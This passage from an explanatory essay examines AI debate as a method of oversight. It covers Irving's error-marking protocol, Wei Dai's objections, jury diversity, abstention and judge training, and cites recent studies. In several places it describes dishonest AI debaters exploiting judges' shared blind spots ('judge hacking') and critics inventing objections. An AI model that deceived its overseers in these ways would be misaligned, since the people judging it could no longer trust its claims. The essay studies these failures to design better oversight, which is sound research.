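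Bob's list of marked questions could be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob once he has seen the statement under debate. This copy, called Cliff, is asked about each question as it comes up. The designers reset him to his saved state every time, so he can't change his answers to suit the way the debate is going. They also ask him about a sample of questions to check that he isn't marking too many. With ε at 1%, he should mark at most about 10 in every 1,000.

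Cliff has to work out in advance which questions will matter, and that could be very hard. Irving would like to build Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same question. Irving is also unsure how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power. They could then protect only against errors whose pattern they can describe efficiently.

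### Which questions count

A bigger problem is deciding which questions to count when measuring ε, because trained debaters don't choose questions at random. Suppose people ordinarily face 100,000 questions and judges get 1,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. If a debate puts 50 questions to the judge and 40 of them come from those 1,000, the judge's error rate in that debate is 80%.

If ε is 1% of ordinary questions, Bob can mark 1,000, which is enough to cover all of the judge's mistakes, including the 40 that matter. But he can also mark all 50 questions in the debate, including the ones the judge gets right, so Alice needs some other way to support her claim even when it is true.

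If ε is instead 1% of the questions that debates actually ask, Bob can mark only one question in every two debates of this length, so almost all 40 mistakes go unmarked. Raising ε to 80% would let him mark all 40 but leave Alice very little to work with.

Designers can find out which questions come up in debates by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the ordinary distribution of questions. In either case, the limit on errors is still an assumption about people, as Irving acknowledges.

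Choosing some of the questions at random can keep a system from steering them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) does this for a person reviewing the claims of a single AI system. In one example, a conference organizer checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The AI system can't lead the organizer away from a conflict, because it doesn't control which requirement comes next. The organizer accepts the schedule after enough checks pass and rejects it if one fails or time runs out.

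The number of checks has to be a compromise, because adding checks exposes more false claims but also rejects more true ones. If each check has a one-in-five chance of exposing a false claim, a false claim has a 4% chance of surviving 14 checks. But if the person wrongly fails 2% of the checks that should pass, a true claim has only a 75% chance of surviving all 14.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure limits false acceptances whatever strategy the AI system uses. But the proof assumes limits on the person's error rates, and these must hold after every possible conversation. It may be impossible to supply such limits for a person with a strong answer bias.

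### Wei Dai's objection

Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that he couldn't see how anyone would verify ε, because many of the questions people want judges to answer have no known answers to check against.

One of Irving's two partial solutions is to compare the judges with a larger team that has more expertise and time, when such a team can produce better answers. This gives designers "some purchase on ε" if they also know the distribution of questions. However, the comparison would only find mistakes that the team doesn't share. For example, a team of safety researchers who all hope a scheme works would confirm a judge's optimism about it.

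Alternatively, designers could raise ε until it starts to interfere with useful work, then lower it a little. Irving said that this option "isn't amazing", but expects to need it for a number of safety settings. The resulting ε may give more or less protection than the judges' errors require.

Dai also gave an example in which the protocol seems to reject nearly everything. The judge always knows whether a program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The judge's answers that bear on that program cover a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overrule them all. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her point without the judge.

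Dai asked whether Bob gets to choose his questions after seeing the topic. In the version with Cliff he does, so the difficulty would affect any narrow subject. If one ordinary question in a thousand concerns passports, a Bob with an ε of 1% can overrule everything the judge knows about them. He can do the same on a specialised question about AI safety, unless Alice can build her case from judgments about other things.

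### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge. Carro and colleagues summarise a 2026 paper on judge hacking in which Voudouris and colleagues make a fuller theoretical argument for juries. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury may reduce that risk. They also call urgently for solutions to judge hacking.

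A simple calculation shows why the jury has to be diverse. It assumes that judges are equally accurate on a question and make their mistakes independently:

| Each judge is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

If three judges each have a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.4³, or 6.4%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 28.8%. The majority is therefore right about 35% of the time. Voting strengthens the judges' shared leaning, so a larger jury of people who lean toward Bali is more likely to choose Bali.

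Now suppose three judges each have a blind spot covering a third of the questions. Each judge is right 30% of the time inside the blind spot and 80% of the time outside it, or 63% overall. If the blind spots don't overlap, every question falls in exactly one judge's blind spot, and the majority is right 74% of the time. If all three judges have the same blind spot, the majority is right 90% of the time outside it and 22% inside it.

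The difference is larger when debaters can choose their sides. They do best before the mixed jury by giving the true answer to every question, whereas before the uniform jury they give the false answer, without anyone objecting, to a third of the questions.

Real AI judges seem to share many blind spots. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well 16 small language models could tell whether another model's solution matched a reference answer. They formed juries of three from the five most accurate models, each of which was right about 89% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be right about 97% of the time. But voting added only 0.06 points to the best single model's accuracy, so the judges must have been making mostly the same mistakes. According to the paper's accuracy figures, the top five all came from two model families,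 Phi-4 and Qwen 3.

Disagreement among jurors isn't proof of useful diversity either. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers had no right answers to compare the verdicts with, so they couldn't tell whether the jurors had different insights or were unreliable, and they didn't use the verdicts for their main findings.

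Letting jurors talk can also undo the benefit of choosing varied jurors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, found that debate among AI judges amplified their preferences for answers in certain positions, for long answers and for the majority view. Laddha and colleagues found that discussion lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. Carro and colleagues found that it helped only their varied panels of seven. Independent votes take less computation than discussion and seem safer.

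### Leaving questions unanswered

If designers know that judges are biased on some kind of question, they can discard the verdicts on those questions. The simplest filter is the judge's own confidence. In the study by Carro and colleagues, keeping only human judges' most confident verdicts raised accuracy from 61% to 75% but discarded 72% of all verdicts. The discarded verdicts were right about 56% of the time, so most of them were of little use.

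But a judge's confidence is a poor indicator of answer bias. The traveller set on Bali, for example, is very sure of that choice. Among the AI judges given beliefs by prompt, agreeing with the belief raised confidence more than being right did. A filter for answer bias would have to exclude debates by subject, and someone would have to know in advance which subjects to exclude.

Irving and Dai discussed how this might work for philosophical questions. Dai thinks people easily accept wrong ideas about these questions and are then hard to talk out of them. Irving compared the situation to physics before relativity. Newton's theory is wrong at very high speeds, and people who know only that theory might never be able to judge its replacement. But they know at what speeds they have tested it. A debater could therefore argue that a question lies outside the tested range and that the judge shouldn't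 answer it. Irving expects judges to follow that argument more easily than the replacement theory.

Dai doubted that anyone could define where a philosophical theory is reliable as clearly as physicists can for physical theories. Irving accepted that the approach limits what people can get from an AI system, because the system may know things that no debate can establish. He thinks this limit could be acceptable if people don't need perfect answers to succeed, for instance to stay ahead in a competition between AI systems.

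The debaters also need a reason to say that a question is out of range. Under the original rules, a debater who says so has to win with that answer, and a judge who is sure the answer is Bali will probably think the question is answerable.

### Training the judge

Irving and colleagues hoped that teaching or practice might make people better judges. Liu and colleagues mention checklists, explicit decision criteria and training as proposed remedies for biased judgment, but they cite evidence that even trained judges show anchoring, hindsight bias (seeing an outcome as more predictable once they know it) and mistakes in statistical reasoning.

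Training an AI judge may provide much of the benefit that an opponent does. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* revisits the experiment in which debaters revealed parts of an image. When the judge stayed fixed, consultancy became less accurate as the agent became more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate was only slightly more accurate than a simpler method that combined the same judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. When the researchers kept training the judge on the agents' current behavior, debate and consultancy worked about equally well.

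That experiment trained the judge on labelled images. The same kind of training on maths problems with known answers could teach a judge to ignore padding, and the lesson might carry over to other subjects. It's harder to see how training would correct an unfounded belief about an unsolved question, because the trainer might share it.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision and argues for using the tools of cognitive science. *Can we trust the judge* proposes modeling debate judges with one such tool, signal detection theory. The theory treats a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from the judge's general tendency to accept claims.

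For example, one judge accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and another accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. Under the theory, they have equal ability, scoring about 1 on its standard scale, but the first judge leans toward accepting claims. If training removed only that lean, the first judge would become the second and accept far fewer false claims. But if half of all claims are true, overall accuracy would rise only from 67% to 69%, because the judge would also reject more true claims. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to believe that an unsafe system is safe than to believe that a safe one is unsafe. To measure the lean, designers again need claims whose truth they know.

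### Making someone argue the unpopular answer

Assigning sides doesn't require knowing which way judges lean, because one debater always has to oppose the answer they favour. Its main drawback is that it rewards a debater for defending a falsehood, which is why Irving and colleagues preferred to let debaters choose freely.

When the critic is allowed to agree with a solution, judges still accept many wrong answers. In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, which allowed this, acceptances of wrong solutions made up between 67% and 100% of the judges' errors, depending on the pair of models. A critic who had to object might have exposed more of the wrong solutions, but it would also have had to invent objections to every correct one. Elasky and colleagues found invented objections in only about 1% of cases on logic puzzles and 3% to 11% on programming problems, and these rates would presumably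 rise if critics had to object.

Telling a model which side to take may not be enough to keep it on that side. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters, which developers had trained to be truthful, would drift toward a shared position and express it in different words, so they made each debater argue consistently from one general belief.

Irving's protocol would need a similar safeguard. If Bob could switch to Alice's side whenever the judge agreed with her, he would have no reason to mark the questions the judge gets wrong.
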